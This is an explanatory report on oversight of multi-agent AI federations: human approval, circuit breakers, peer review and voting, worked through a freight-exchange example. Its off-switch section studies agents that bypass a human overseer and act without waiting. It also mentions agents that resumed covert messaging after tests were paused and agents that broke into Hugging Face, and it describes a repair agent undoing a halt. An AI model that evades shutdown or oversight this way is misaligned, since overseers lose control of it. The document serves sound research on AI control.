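The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

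None of these duties applies yet. The main high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force six days earlier, postponed them. As Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains, the date is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed uses within areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, it is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new dates apply to the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

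Even then, Article 14 may have little bearing on the freight exchange. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that the Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent's classification depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that only books trucks probably is not. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standard for human oversight was still a draft. Article 14 also does not specify which of several owners should approve a change that affects them all. Its two-person rule is still a useful model for a federation because it requires each person to verify the match separately.

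### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon offers a recent example of extra approval for changes that could cause widespread damage, although the company disputes an important part of the story. In early March 2026 its retail website had several serious outages, including one of about six hours that stopped customers from checking out. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report on internal documents that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single fault could do extensive damage. The documents named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. According to the newspaper, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

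Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. No AI-written code was involved, and Amazon says its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and that the reference to AI-assisted changes had been deleted from the later one.

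The broadcaster NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to have two people review their work before making any coding change, and had to use a documentation and approval tool and an automated system that applied Amazon's reliability rules. Amazon's denial concerns special rules for AI-assisted work, so it does not clearly contradict this report.

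One of the outages supports the case for enforcing approval in software. According to NDTV, an outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders after someone deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. A system that rejects unapproved changes would have blocked this one, though a reviewer might still have approved it.

The reset should have ended around June 2026, but no public figures seem to show whether the new reviews made outages rarer or how much they slowed work. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because Amazon reportedly tightened human review, documentation and automated checks together. Amazon is also a single company that can order its engineers to follow a procedure, while the members of the freight exchange would have to agree on one. The changes at Amazon also came from people using AI tools, not from agents acting for rival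 owners.

### The loss of speed

One objection is that human approval gives up the speed for which companies use agents. In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued against treating human approval as the "gold standard" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). Brandwine's main concern was approval fatigue, in which reviewers check requests less carefully after repeated requests. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, adds the economic point that agents slow to human speed if every action needs a review. Hembree also observes that Amazon sells services for running agents and would profit if customers dropped these reviews.

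The staff time required depends on how many decisions need approval. Suppose the exchange's 400 agents each take 50 actions a day, or 20,000 in all. At one minute per action, reviewing everything would take 333 hours a day, the work of about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. If only ten actions a day had system-wide impact, one approver could spend 20 minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. Brandwine also proposed reserving human approval for cases that need it.

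This reply is weaker in an emergency. If the current rule sends trucks towards a closed bridge, waiting for approval also causes harm. The members could approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as returning to the last approved rule, and have a person review their use afterwards. That works only for emergencies the members have foreseen. If harm can spread within seconds, as in automated trading, a person cannot respond in time, and any protection has to be automatic.

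### Blame for failures the approver could not prevent

Approval may also make the wrong person answer for a failure. Suppose a panel member approves the port change after reading an accurate summary and seeing a successful test. Because of a hidden fault, the routing service then misreads the new rule and sends hundreds of trucks to the wrong terminal. The approver could not have found the fault but is the only person named on the record. The members may be tempted to blame the approver and leave the service as it is. According to Hembree, IBM has called this kind of reliance on a person in the loop "liability laundering".

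Amazon's public statements show that the cause given for a failure depends on how far back the account goes. When the Financial Times linked Amazon's coding tool Kiro to a December 2025 interruption of a cloud service, the company blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. That may be correct, but someone designed the system that allowed one wrong setting to have this effect, and Amazon's statement about the March outages acknowledged a problem of that kind.

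Supporters of approval can reply that the members' agreement should divide responsibility before anything goes wrong. The approver would be responsible for checking that the request was complete, that the affected members had a say and that no visible warning was ignored. The furniture company would remain liable for its agent, and whoever runs the routing service would be responsible for the hidden fault. Approval would then add a second duty without removing the owner's responsibility, which also addresses the worry that a second reviewer weakens an owner's incentive to be careful. Amazon's practice, as Brandwine describes it, similarly keeps the owner's responsibility visible by giving each agent a separate identity and logging on whose behalf it acted.

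The approver also needs a real chance to refuse. The record should show what information they received and how long they had, and they should be free to say that they cannot judge the request. Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to supply the means of oversight.

However, the more the agreement protects approvers from blame, the less their approval adds to accountability. An approver can fairly be held responsible only for what they could have noticed and stopped. If proposals are too complex for any available person to judge, an approver can still give valid consent, but the members cannot reasonably hold that person responsible for the outcome.

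## The case for automatic limits and halts

Human approval cannot prevent the rush to one carrier in case (c), because there is no proposal to approve. Supporters of automatic limits therefore want circuit breakers. These rules slow or stop activity when a measured sign of danger passes a set threshold, and people investigate afterwards.

The main argument for automatic limits and halts is speed. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, points out that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often won't be able to oversee them in real time and must put safeguards in place beforehand. *Distributional AGI Safety*, also by Tomašev and colleagues, adds that a capable group of agents might overwhelm human reviewers with requests or manipulate them. An automatic cap on bookings per minute, by contrast, works the same way however many bookings the agents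 attempt.

People would still have a large role under this view. The freight exchange's members would choose the limits, write them into their agreement, analyse each halt and decide when to restart. They would consent once to a rule instead of to each action, which partly addresses the concern about legitimacy that motivates requiring human approval.

### From alarm to restart

*Distributional AGI Safety* contains a detailed proposal for circuit breakers in markets of agents. Tomašev and colleagues present an untested design, intended for much larger networks than today's.

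Software first tracks signs of trouble across the whole market, such as volatility, a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of a resource, or agents creating new tools at a high rate. A jump in transactions could mean that agents are reacting to one another in a loop. If agents are making tools quickly, it could mean that they are gaining abilities as a group that nobody has assessed.

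When a measurement passes its limit, the system starts with a small response, such as raising the cost of transactions or limiting how many requests it accepts from unusually fast agents or from one part of the market. The most drastic response is to pause all non-essential activity everywhere. The members would have to define "non-essential" in advance, since nobody would have time to debate it during a halt.

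A halt automatically refers the anomaly for analysis. Full operation resumes once the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, brought under control. Classification matters because a price war, a faulty data feed and an attack can all cause the same surge but need different remedies. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages again a day after paused tests resumed, which illustrates the danger of restarting too early.

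Han and Boyle argue that stopping needs less evidence than restarting. They suggest that restrictions approved in advance for a specific risk should take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards, while lifting them should require new evidence and independent approval. In their delivery example, when a closed region reopens, the agents can reuse what they know about its roads, but the system rejects any approval from before the closure.

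Tomašev and colleagues also consider slowing agents at all times with a tiny tax on every interaction between them. At one cent per price request, an agent that asks for ten quotes pays ten cents, and one that sends carriers 50,000 requests pays $500. They accept that such a tax has drawbacks, including that a rich company can simply pay it.

### Delays and clearance periods

A halt is of little use if every transaction is already final. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting action in the market. The delays give providers, regulators and other agents more time to respond, and slow the feedback loops in which agents react to one another's moves.

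A clearance period begins only after two agents have agreed on a deal. Suppose that at 2:00 p.m. an agent books 30 trucks instead of three. If the clearance period is one hour, the agent's owner can cancel the extra 27 until 3:00 p.m. without negotiating with the carrier. The carrier has to know that the booking is provisional, or it might turn away other customers or hire drivers in the meantime. For high-value commitments, Reid and colleagues also suggest that the members' agreement should include cancellation periods and name arbitrators.

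Delays can make a rush of bookings worse if they hide information. Suppose the exchange holds 200 bookings for ten minutes without telling anyone. The carrier sees no new demand and keeps its price low, so more agents book, and then all the orders arrive together. To avoid this, the exchange could subtract the held bookings from the capacity it displays.

### A rush to one carrier

To detect the rush in case (c), the exchange has to count bookings across all 400 agents. Suppose that on a busy day no more than 20 agents switch to the same carrier within ten minutes, and that the members agree on these limits:

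| Agents switching to one carrier within ten minutes | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| 40 | Bookings with that carrier cost 2% more |
| 80 | New bookings with that carrier stay provisional for 20 minutes |
| 150 | The exchange accepts no new bookings with any carrier, except for urgent goods such as medicines |

At 10:00 a carrier with room for 100 more shipments cuts its price by 3%. By 10:02, 40 agents have switched to it. The surcharge now cancels most of the discount, but the carrier is still slightly cheaper, so more agents switch. The total reaches 80 at 10:04 and 150 at 10:07, when the pause begins. If each agent has made one booking, 80 bookings are final and 70 are provisional. The carrier can honour all the final bookings and 20 of the provisional ones, and the exchange can release the other 50 without breaking a contract. If 300 agents had booked without any of these controls,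 200 shipments would have had no truck.

The third response covers every carrier because agents that cannot use the cheapest one would otherwise rush to the next cheapest. It also has to stop the 20-minute clock, or the provisional bookings would become final during the investigation.

The pause triggers an alert to a person on duty, with the counts, the recent prices and a list of the provisional bookings. By 10:20 they have confirmed that the price cut was genuine and that nobody tampered with the data. The exchange then caps the carrier's bookings at its real capacity and discards all old quotes. From 10:25 it readmits the agents in random groups of 50, two minutes apart, so that they do not all return with the same plan at the same moment.

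### Stopping agents that have started other agents

The pause in this example stops bookings but leaves the agents running. If the agents are causing harm in some other way, the exchange may need to shut them down, which is harder for a group than for one agent. Suppose the fruit importer's agent has started three helpers, and one of these has hired another company's customs agent. Shutting down the importer's agent would leave the other four running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want any system for interrupting agents to track every process those agents have started or delegated elsewhere.

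Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent that coordinates helper agents should pass a shutdown signal on to them. This fails if the coordinating agent crashes before it sends the signal, so they also propose a time limit after which a helper shuts itself down. If helpers must renew their permission to run every 30 minutes, an abandoned one can continue for at most half an hour. A shorter limit would stop it sooner but could end useful work during a brief network fault. A third safeguard is a cap on how many helpers can run at once and how many resources they can use. With a cap of five helpers per agent, the exchange's 400 agents could have at most 2,000 helpers to trace at once.

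Agents that keep the system running can accidentally undo a halt. In Han and Boyle's delivery example, a supervisor cuts a communication link to stop vehicles from entering a closed region. A repair agent sees only a broken link, so it builds a new one and the deliveries resume. Han and Boyle would let repair agents propose such changes but not make them. A separate process, which the agents cannot alter, would approve only repairs that keep the restriction in force.

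A partial stop can also leave the agents that are still running unable to finish their work. If the exchange halts the agent that books refrigerated trucks but not the one that schedules unloading, a container of fruit could be left on a hot quay. It is often safer to stop agents from taking on new work and let them finish or hand over what they have started, unless that work is itself the danger.

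The customs agent is the hardest to stop because it belongs to another company and may run on another platform. Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought platform operators together to agree on joint halts. Even if the members settle who may order a joint halt, it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting other companies' business.

### Agents that would wait alone but not together

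Agents might also refuse a shutdown signal that relies on their cooperation. Researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it allows people to correct it or switch it off. The standard model of corrigibility comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In this model, an agent can act without asking, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either approve the action or switch the agent off. The agent does not know how much the action is worth to the person. If the person reliably allows good actions and blocks bad ones, the agent loses nothing by waiting and may avoid a mistake.

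Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, asked whether agents that would each wait alone would also wait as a group. In their model the person sometimes errs. If an action is worth $u$, the person approves it with probability

$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more erratic choices. Suppose the agent's belief about $u$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent then prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

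$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

An agent that is unsure of the action's value therefore waits. One that is confident, or that considers the person unreliable, does not.

In the main example, a company has two advertising campaigns. A separate agent controls each, and one manager can stop either. Both $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are 1, so an agent waits if $|\mu|$ is at most 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, so each would wait if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and are jointly worth $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$.

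Suppose both agents plan to wait for the manager. The first expects 0.39 from waiting but 0.41 from launching its campaign at once, so it launches. The second now expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. The first agent's expected value falls to −0.10, but going back to waiting would lower it to −0.18, because the manager might then run only the second campaign. Both agents therefore bypass the manager, although they would have expected 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

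The first agent's choice depends on what its action adds once the second agent has acted:

$$z = (0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2) - u_2 = 0.4(u_1 - u_2).$$

Under the first agent's beliefs, $z$ has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The condition for waiting now requires a mean of at most 0.16, so the agent acts. If the campaigns' values added up, $z$ would equal $u_1$, and the other agent would make no difference. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case any number of agents that would each wait alone also wait together. But even a small departure from this case can break the guarantee. For example, if running both campaigns brought a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would expect 0.55 and stop waiting.

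Groups of agents do not always resist. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) identifies special cases in which designers can make agents defer to a person by giving them suitable beliefs about the game and the person's rationality.

On the freight exchange, the combined value of several bookings is rarely the sum of their separate values, because one booking can take the space that another needs. But the model has only two agents, one overseer and no communication, and real language-model agents may not weigh their options as the model's agents do. The model's agents can also bypass the off switch. The exchange can prevent this by having its booking service refuse orders during a halt, so that the halt doesn't depend on the agents choosing to wait. That works only if the agents cannot book elsewhere, for instance by emailing the carrier.

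### Halts on the US stock market

Stock markets are the main precedent for circuit breakers. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6%. The financial industry adopted a market-wide circuit breaker the following year, partly to give traders more time to assess information, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*. The current version dates from 2013, as the trading firm Optiver explains in *Market-wide circuit breakers*. It compares the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with its level at the previous day's close. People's Pundit Daily (2020) gives these rules:

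| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Shares and related futures (contracts to buy or sell later at a set price) stop together, so traders cannot move from one to the other. Optiver divides the 15 minutes into a ten-minute halt and a five-minute auction. The auction gathers orders before normal trading resumes, much as the freight exchange readmits its agents in stages.

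In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the rule halted trading four times. US exchanges and an industry regulator examined those halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which they prepared at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal market regulator. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found that share returns generally stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed.

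Critics worry that a circuit breaker can make a halt more likely. Traders who expect a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, which pushes prices towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. The WFE researchers found the opposite in March 2020, when traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The WFE represents exchanges, which operate circuit breakers, and its study covers only four halts in one month. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts.

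A circuit breaker may also do harm on days when it never trips. According to MIT Sloan, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen and co-authors, used a mathematical model to compare markets with and without a breaker, and found that the breaker generally lowered share prices. Chen also questioned whether the stock market needed so many pauses in March 2020, when it was responding to a real economic shock.

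Agents might be more prone to a magnet effect than traders were. If an agent on the freight exchange can see that 140 others have switched and that bookings stop at 150, it has a reason to book immediately. The members could reduce this effect by hiding the count and varying the limit, which would also make it harder for agents to stay just below the limit.

The comparison with agents is weak in several other ways. The stock market has a widely accepted index, while a federation has to invent its own measure of danger and may choose a bad one. Even the stock market's measure can miss a crisis. According to IEX, the market-wide rule had tripped only once before 2020, in October 1997, so it did not trip in the flash crash of 2010, which Tomašev and colleagues cite as a warning about agents.

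A pause in share trading leaves everyone owning the same shares, but a pause in freight can spoil food or idle a factory. Traders can use a 15-minute halt to read the news and reconsider, while an agent might finish its reasoning in seconds and then wait to place the same order. A pause for agents therefore helps only if it brings new information or gives a person time to change something. US exchanges already have common rules and a common regulator, whereas agents that work across several platforms may have neither.

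### A needless halt or a late one

Total shutdown is not automatically the cautious choice. Han and Boyle observe that it satisfies any limit on risk but fails any requirement to keep some service running. The members therefore have to compare the cost of a halt with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let $H$ be the cost of the halt, $L$ the loss it would prevent if the danger is real, and $p$ the probability that the danger is real. Halting is worthwhile on average if

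$$pL > H.$$

Suppose a full pause costs the five companies $15,000 in late pickups. If the rush is real, the pause keeps 200 shipments from losing their trucks, which saves $600 each, or $120,000 in total. The pause is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in eight is genuine. Suppose the surcharge costs only $300 and prevents a quarter of the loss, or $30,000. It is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 100 is genuine. This is a good reason to use graded responses, with mild measures starting on weaker evidence than a full pause requires.

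A late halt can be the worst outcome. If it begins only after all 300 bookings are final, it prevents almost nothing, and the companies pay for both the halt and the stranded shipments. Clearance periods reduce this risk by keeping bookings reversible for longer, so the members can wait for better evidence before stopping everything.

This calculation leaves out how members might respond to needless halts. If the exchange stops every week for no good reason, they may start to label ordinary goods as urgent or book with carriers by phone. A halt would then apply to fewer bookings when a real rush came. The average also obscures differences between members, since a 20-minute pause may matter little to the furniture company but could make the fruit importer miss a ship.

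The quantity $p$ is the hardest to estimate, because federations of agents are too new to have a record of past rushes. Before giving the rule any power, the members could run it in the background for a few months and log each time it would have acted. They would learn how often it raises false alarms in ordinary trade, but probably not how it performs in a real rush, since one might not happen in that time.

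## The case for review by other agents under the federation's own rules

A circuit breaker can detect that 150 agents have switched to one carrier, but it can't check whether the carrier's price cut is genuine. Another member's agent could find out in seconds by asking the carrier. Supporters of peer review therefore want members to use their own agents, and the institutions they have agreed on, to check decisions that bind them all. The owners would write the rules, and their agents would do most of the reviewing.

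One argument for peer review is speed. When somebody proposes a new payment provider in case (b), five agents can read the whole contract in minutes, at any hour. Another is that the agents know their own trades. The fruit importer's agent knows which refrigerated carriers refuse to wait a month for their money, and an approver from outside the trade might not think to ask about that. Peer review also avoids a single point of failure. A lone approver may be absent, bribed or misled, while five reviewers with different owners are less likely to all fail at once. How much less likely depends on how the members divide the power to decide and whether the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

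### Three factories and a responsibility gap

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, show exactly when agents can protect a group from one another's mistakes. They describe a decision process as a graph. At each node with outgoing arrows, one agent chooses which arrow to follow. The process ends at nodes with no outgoing arrows, and some of these endings are harmful.

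An agent's strategy fixes its choice at every node it controls. A strategy avoids harm from a given node if following it from there prevents every harmful ending, whatever the other agents do. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if it had such a strategy at some point on the way to that outcome. This definition builds on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed and partly disputed in 1969. A harmful outcome for which no agent is responsible in this sense falls in the responsibility gap.

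In their example, three factories stand between three lakes, and each must dump its waste into one of the two beside it. Factory 1 can use lake A or B, factory 2 can use B or C, and factory 3 can use C or A. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die. The harm to avoid is fish dying in any lake, so moving the damage to another lake does not excuse a factory. The factories choose in order, and each sees the earlier choices.

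| Factory 1 | Factory 2 | Factory 3 | Result | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | Fish die in A | Factory 3 |
| A | B | C | All fish survive | – |
| A | C | A | Fish die in A | Nobody |
| A | C | C | Fish die in C | Nobody |
| B | B | A | Fish die in B | Nobody |
| B | B | C | Fish die in B | Nobody |
| B | C | A | All fish survive | – |
| B | C | C | Fish die in C | Factory 3 |

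Four of the six harmful outcomes are in the gap. Factory 2 is not held responsible when it picks lake C after factory 1 has picked A, even though that choice makes the fish's death certain, because it could not have guaranteed their survival. If it had picked B, factory 3 could still have killed them by picking A. Mohsen and Naumov treat removing the last chance of a good outcome as a separate form of responsibility, and argue that counting it as well would not raise the level of oversight that a process can reach.

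Putting factories 2 and 3 under one company closes the gap, because that company can always respond to factory 1 by using the two remaining lakes. Combining factories 1 and 2 doesn't, since the company would still depend on factory 3. If all three factories chose at the same moment, none of them would ever be responsible for anything.

### Six factories and two safeguards

A process has peer k-oversight if at least $k$ agents could each have prevented every harmful outcome. With $k = 1$ there is no responsibility gap. With $k = 2$ the group can survive one faulty or malicious agent, because a second agent can still prevent the harm.

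Mohsen and Naumov show this with six factories that belong to one company. Three AI agents make the factories' choices: Red for factories 1 and 4, which can use lakes A and B; Amber for 2 and 5, which can use B and C; and Green for 3 and 6, which can use C and A. Standards have improved, so a lake's fish die only if all four factories beside it use that lake.

If each lake has received one load after the first three factories have dumped their waste, each can receive at most two more, so no fish will die. Otherwise, one lake has received two loads, another has received one, and the third has received none. Only the lake with two loads is in danger. Two of the remaining factories stand beside it, controlled by different agents, and either agent can save the fish by dumping in its factory's other lake. If the fish die anyway, both agents are responsible.

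Two agents would have been enough, one controlling factories 1 to 3 and the other controlling factories 4 to 6. Either can spread its three loads evenly, and then no lake can receive more than three. This is an instance of a general theorem that whenever some division of control gives k-oversight, some division among just $k$ agents does too. Adding more reviewers than that does not by itself add this kind of protection.

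Mohsen and Naumov also give an algorithm that finds such a division, or shows that none exists, in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the graph. It works by numbering the nodes:

- A node gets 0 if harm is unavoidable from there.
- An unnumbered node gets 1 if some choice there leads to a 0, or if every choice leads to a node that already has a number.
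- The algorithm continues in the same way with 2, 3 and so on. Nodes that never get a number cannot lead to harm.

A single move can lower the number by at most one, and at every node at least one move does not lower it. So if the process starts at a node numbered $k$, any route to harm must include a drop from $k$ to $k-1$, a later drop from $k-1$ to $k-2$, and so on down to 0. The algorithm gives all nodes numbered 1 to one agent, all nodes numbered 2 to another, and so on up to $k$. Each agent could have avoided the drop at its own level, so all $k$ are responsible. In the three-factory example, the starting node is numbered 1, so no division of control can provide two-oversight there.

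This would be hard to apply to the freight exchange. The graph can become huge, since six choices between two options give 64 endings and 20 such choices give more than a million. The members would also have to agree in advance on which endings are harmful. And the algorithm assumes that somebody can assign any decision to any agent. One company can do that with its own factories, but the furniture company will not let a rival's agent control its shipments. Even checking a process for gaps can be difficult. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) places its version of this task in a class of problems with no known polynomial-time method.

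### The power to prevent harm and the duty to use it

An agent that can prevent harm may still fail to do so. Peer k-oversight concerns what agents are able to do, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will pay attention or care about the result.

Having several agents who could each step in may even make inaction more likely. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) treat this as a defect that can lead to a bystander effect or a "circle of blame". In their example, the US President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto. Either could have made the bill law, so each can blame the other. They prove that when agents decide in turn, knowing all earlier choices, only an "elected dictatorship" rules out such shared responsibility. In that arrangement, the process always reaches a point where one agent can settle the outcome alone.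 The redundancy that protects a group from one bad agent therefore also makes it less clear who was supposed to act.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried six forms of peer review in programming teams, but it did not reliably fix the behavioural version of this problem. Either each programmer had a dedicated reviewer, the programmers reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everything. In three of the six forms, reviewers were also told to test the safety of the whole system and demand changes. Similarly, the agents that broke into Hugging Face could veto one another's plans, but the attack went ahead.

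Authority over the whole result worked better. In another of their experiments, teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made ethically dubious requests, such as help with predatory lending. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored worse on ethics than a single agent's. Adding an independent ethics lead, outside the normal chain of command and with explicit authority over the team, raised the score above the single agent's. Teams with both the lead and a shared safety document scored highest. This is moderate evidence, because another AI model did the scoring and the gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the newer models.

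The freight exchange could combine the two ideas by giving several members' agents the power to block a change to the routing rule and giving one named agent the duty to test the change and report. If the named agent failed, the others could still step in, but nobody could assume that someone else was doing the testing.

### Voting on a new payment provider

In case (b) the members will probably vote instead of giving each agent control over particular steps. Suppose each of the five companies has one reviewing agent, and each agent wrongly approves a harmful proposal 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five approve it is

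$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086,$$

or about 0.9%. A stricter rule catches more harmful proposals but also blocks more harmless ones. The last column assumes that each agent approves a harmless proposal 90% of the time, independently of the others.

| Approvals required | Harmful proposals passed, independent errors | Harmful proposals passed, identical errors | Harmless proposals passed, independent errors |
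|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.9% | 10% | 99% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 10% | 92% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 10% | 59% |

If all five agents make the same mistakes, five votes catch no more harmful proposals than one. Even a modest overlap in their mistakes removes most of the benefit of extra votes. Suppose that all five agents wrongly approve 5% of harmful proposals because the same thing misleads them, such as a clause in the provider's contract. On the rest they err independently, at a rate that keeps each agent's overall error rate on harmful proposals at 10%. The three-of-five rule then lets through about 5.1% of harmful proposals and the four-of-five rule about 5.0%, so the stricter rule adds almost no safety.

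Such overlap is common among language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. Buying reviewers from different developers is therefore not enough, and the members would do better to give them different evidence as well. One agent could test the provider's software, another read the contract, and a third contact the provider's existing customers.

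But if the reviewers know different things, a simple vote count can ignore something only one of them knows. Suppose only the fruit importer's agent realises that the new provider pays carriers after 30 days and that the refrigerated carriers will leave. It votes no, the other four vote yes, and the proposal passes under either the three-of-five or the four-of-five rule. The members could require reviewers to explain their objections before the final vote, and could let a single specific objection delay the decision for a day or two. This would be somewhat slower, but it would make better use of the local knowledge that led the members to choose peer review.

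Majority voting also creates a responsibility gap. Mohsen and Naumov describe three agents who vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat. All three vote no and the cat dies, though none could have saved it alone. Similarly, if all five companies' agents approve a disastrous payment provider under a three-of-five rule, no single agent could have stopped it. Requiring all five approvals would give every agent a veto and achieve five-oversight, but it would block about 41% of harmless proposals.

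A veto also protects against taking a harmful action but not against failing to take a necessary one. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use the example of launching an American nuclear missile, which requires an order from the President and two officers who turn their keys at the same moment. Any of the three can prevent a wrongful launch, but none can guarantee a launch that should happen. They prove that a yes-or-no process has a responsible agent for every outcome only if every path through it includes a point where one agent can decide the outcome either way. So a veto suits the exchange while its current payment provider works well. If that provider were close to bankruptcy, refusing to switch could be the harmful choice, and nobody would be responsible for it.

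### One vote for each owner

The exchange has 400 agents, owned by just five companies. Suppose the companies own 210, 80, 50, 40 and 20 agents. If every agent had a vote, the largest company could win every simple majority alone. The smallest could then start 500 more copies of its agent and control 520 of 900 votes, or about 58%.

Security researchers call the use of many identities to gain influence a Sybil attack. Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, analyses it for systems that decide which agents may act. If every agent gets an equal share of the available actions and the rule ignores ownership, an owner with $m$ of the $N$ agents receives

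$$S = \frac{m}{N},$$

which approaches 1 as the owner registers more agents. With an equal quota for each of $M$ owners, none can receive more than $1/M$, however many agents it has. Fernandez proves this for shares of permitted actions, not for votes, but the same counting applies to both.

Counting by owner also better serves the purpose of a vote, which is to add an independent opinion. A company's agents usually share instructions and data, and often a model, so their 210 votes are closer to one opinion than to 210 independent ones.

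The quota works only if the exchange knows who owns each agent. Otherwise, a company could enrol four new subsidiaries as separate members. The agreement should treat companies under common control as one owner and require new members to disclose who controls them. Equal votes also give a company that ships ten containers a month the same say as one that ships a thousand. The members could instead weight votes by freight volume or contributions, as long as a company can't gain votes by starting more agents.

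### AgentCity's separation of powers

A vote settles only one proposal, so a federation that relies on its own agents for review also needs rules about who may propose a change, who carries it out and who deals with violations. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) sets out a detailed design for agents that belong to many owners. It borrows the separation of powers from national constitutions, with agents making the operating rules, software carrying them out and people judging disputes.

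The rules are smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read these contracts, even though the agents' reasoning is hard to inspect. People write the rules of procedure and the basic contracts, which set the system's purpose and hard limits. Agents cannot change either of these and write only the contracts for particular work, which set its budgets, deadlines and quality standards.

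A proposal needs at least five sponsors. One of the system's built-in agents publishes relevant performance data, and the voters take a straw poll, then hold up to three rounds of discussion, speaking in random order. Agents then vote by ranking all the options, and at least 60% of them must take part. The option that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons wins. Before it takes effect, software checks it against the basic contracts and rejects it if, for example, it exceeds the budget. Software also checks that the final contract matches what the agents approved.

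While an agent works, a monitoring program uses two independent measures to compare the agent's behaviour with its past record. An anomaly triggers an automatic freeze, which can stop harm before a person has looked at the case. This monitoring would probably catch an agent that suddenly began to rewrite the routing rule in case (a), but it might miss the rush in case (c), where each booking looks ordinary.

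An Override Panel of human adjudicators can freeze or release operations, amend the basic contracts and order penalties. At least five adjudicators must take part, and a two-thirds majority can penalise one of their own. When an agent is penalised, its owner is liable and can lose a deposit. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which describes the same architecture, calls this human role "reactive" and the agents' lawmaking "pro-active". People therefore set the limits beforehand, but decide mainly after something has gone wrong.

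The panel may not include anyone linked to a participating agent. The five freight companies would therefore have to fill it with outsiders instead of their own staff. So even a design built around self-government depends on people independent of the members.

Ruan and Zhang chose one vote per agent, with a deposit for each registered agent to discourage Sybil attacks. The deposit makes extra votes expensive, but a rich company could still buy them. To detect voting blocs, the system also flags agents whose rankings are suspiciously similar. Agents that run on the same model may rank options alike without colluding, so false alarms seem likely. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that small groups, or groups that cooperate only on important votes, could escape detection. They also assume that the built-in agents that run debates and draft contracts are trustworthy, which leaves a possible single point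 of failure.

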